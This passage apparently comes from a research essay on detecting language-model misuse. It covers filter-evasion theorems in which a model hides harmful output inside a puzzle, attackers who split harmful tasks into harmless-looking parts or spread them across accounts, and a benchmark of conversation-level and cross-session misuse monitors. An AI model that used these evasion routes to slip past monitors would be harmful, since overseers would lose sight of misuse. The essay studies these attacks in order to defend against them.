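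Another theorem covers output filters. For any model, there is a second model with a similar running time that produces harmful outputs, and no efficient filter can distinguish these from the first model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. An idealised judge, which neither the model nor the filter can consult, determines what is harmful. In the proof, the second model hides a harmful message inside a puzzle in its output, and any practical filter would take far too long to solve the puzzle.

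Neither proof rules out a detector that reads activations. In the prompt theorem, the model has to recover the hidden request before it can obey, and a probe could read the recovered request without solving the puzzle. In the output theorem, the model has the harmful message before hiding it. Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters outside the model's architecture and weights. The proofs show that such filters can fail, which may be a reason to look inside the model, but they give no evidence that a probe would succeed.

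Ball and colleagues' discussion of an idealised judge raises a simpler problem that doesn't involve cryptography. They imagine an AI system writing a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. If the harm from a plan depends on facts about the world that the model doesn't have, the model can write the plan without representing the harm. Access to the activations wouldn't reveal the harm, for the same reason as in the split task.

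### How much misuse the narrower claim covers

A supporter of the necessity claim can reply that it was meant only for outputs that are harmful in themselves. This is a fair reading of Zou and colleagues, who limited their claims in much the same way. On this reading, the split task is not a counterexample, but the claim also does not cover misuse that consists of ordinary answers.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites real cases of such misuse. According to press reports, the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He reportedly did not ask directly how to build a bomb. The paper also describes people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. A cover letter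 or interview answer is harmless text, and the harm comes from who sends it.

Brown and colleagues say that this kind of misuse is common, but neither they nor the other studies here measure what share of misuse it makes up. We can't estimate that share from reports of individual cases, because they include only misuse that somebody discovered, and safeguards may already have stopped many people who asked directly.

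How much of the harm lies outside any single answer probably varies by type. Fraud relies mostly on text that would be fine if it were true. Detailed instructions for a nerve agent are harmful whoever receives them, so a probe on single answers could detect more of that misuse. But an attacker may be able to avoid requesting the complete instructions. In Brown and colleagues' tests on difficult biology questions, a weak model without safeguards often did better when it sent harmless-looking parts of the problem to a stronger model.

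They also made a two-dimensional map of Llama-3-8B's activations on these prompts at one hidden layer. Jailbreak prompts were near the harmful questions that models refuse, while the split-up parts were mostly near ordinary questions. Such maps distort distances, and this one covers prompts rather than answers. But the pattern is what we would expect if the model represented each part as the ordinary question it appears to be.

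### Monitoring across exchanges

A monitor that links a user's exchanges has information that no single answer contains. Suppose a service has a million ordinary users, 1% of whom ask for A, 1% for B and 1% for C, independently of one another. Ten attackers ask for all three. Flagging everyone who asks for A catches the attackers and about 10,000 ordinary users, while flagging only people who ask for all three still catches the attackers but only about one ordinary user.

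Real requests aren't independent, since a student of the subject may have good reasons to ask for all three parts. Monitoring also requires knowing which combinations are dangerous, and an attacker who splits the requests across three accounts will look like three different people.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested how much seeing the whole conversation helps a monitor. They used 582 harmful tasks, each split into 3 to 13 requests, and similar harmless tasks. An AI agent carried out the requests in a simulated environment. The monitors were language models that read the text without access to activations. The table shows results with Gemma 4 as the monitor and a false positive rate of at most 10%. A flag counts as well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the action that completes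 the task.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, judging the purpose of the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |

It clearly helped to see the whole conversation, but the monitor that saw one message at a time still flagged 78.4% of the harmful tasks. Many of these tasks therefore contained a step that looked suspicious by itself. In one example, the agent drafts an email to steal passwords. That makes these tasks easier to detect than the abstract task, in which every answer is ordinary.

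Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The monitors also reacted to harmful requests that the agent refused. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which it refused at the first harmful step.

To catch an attacker who starts a new conversation for each part of a task, a monitor must combine information across conversations. *Magnet* (2026) uses a language model to identify which capabilities from a fixed list the assistant's outputs supply in each session, then adds up what the user has obtained across sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that groups related transcripts from different accounts and sends only suspicious groups to a language model. The paper reports that this monitor catches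 distributed misuse earlier and more often than a comparable standard monitor, but that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

Probes could contribute to a system like *Magnet*. Its list covers what an answer supplies, so filling it in requires a representation of content but not recognition of harm. A probe for each capability might provide the marks with less computation than a language model, and a separate program with access to more than one answer could decide which combinations are dangerous. None of these studies tests this design. It would rely on premise 1, the safest part of the argument, but the company would have to keep a record of what each person has asked for, including the many who have done nothing wrong.
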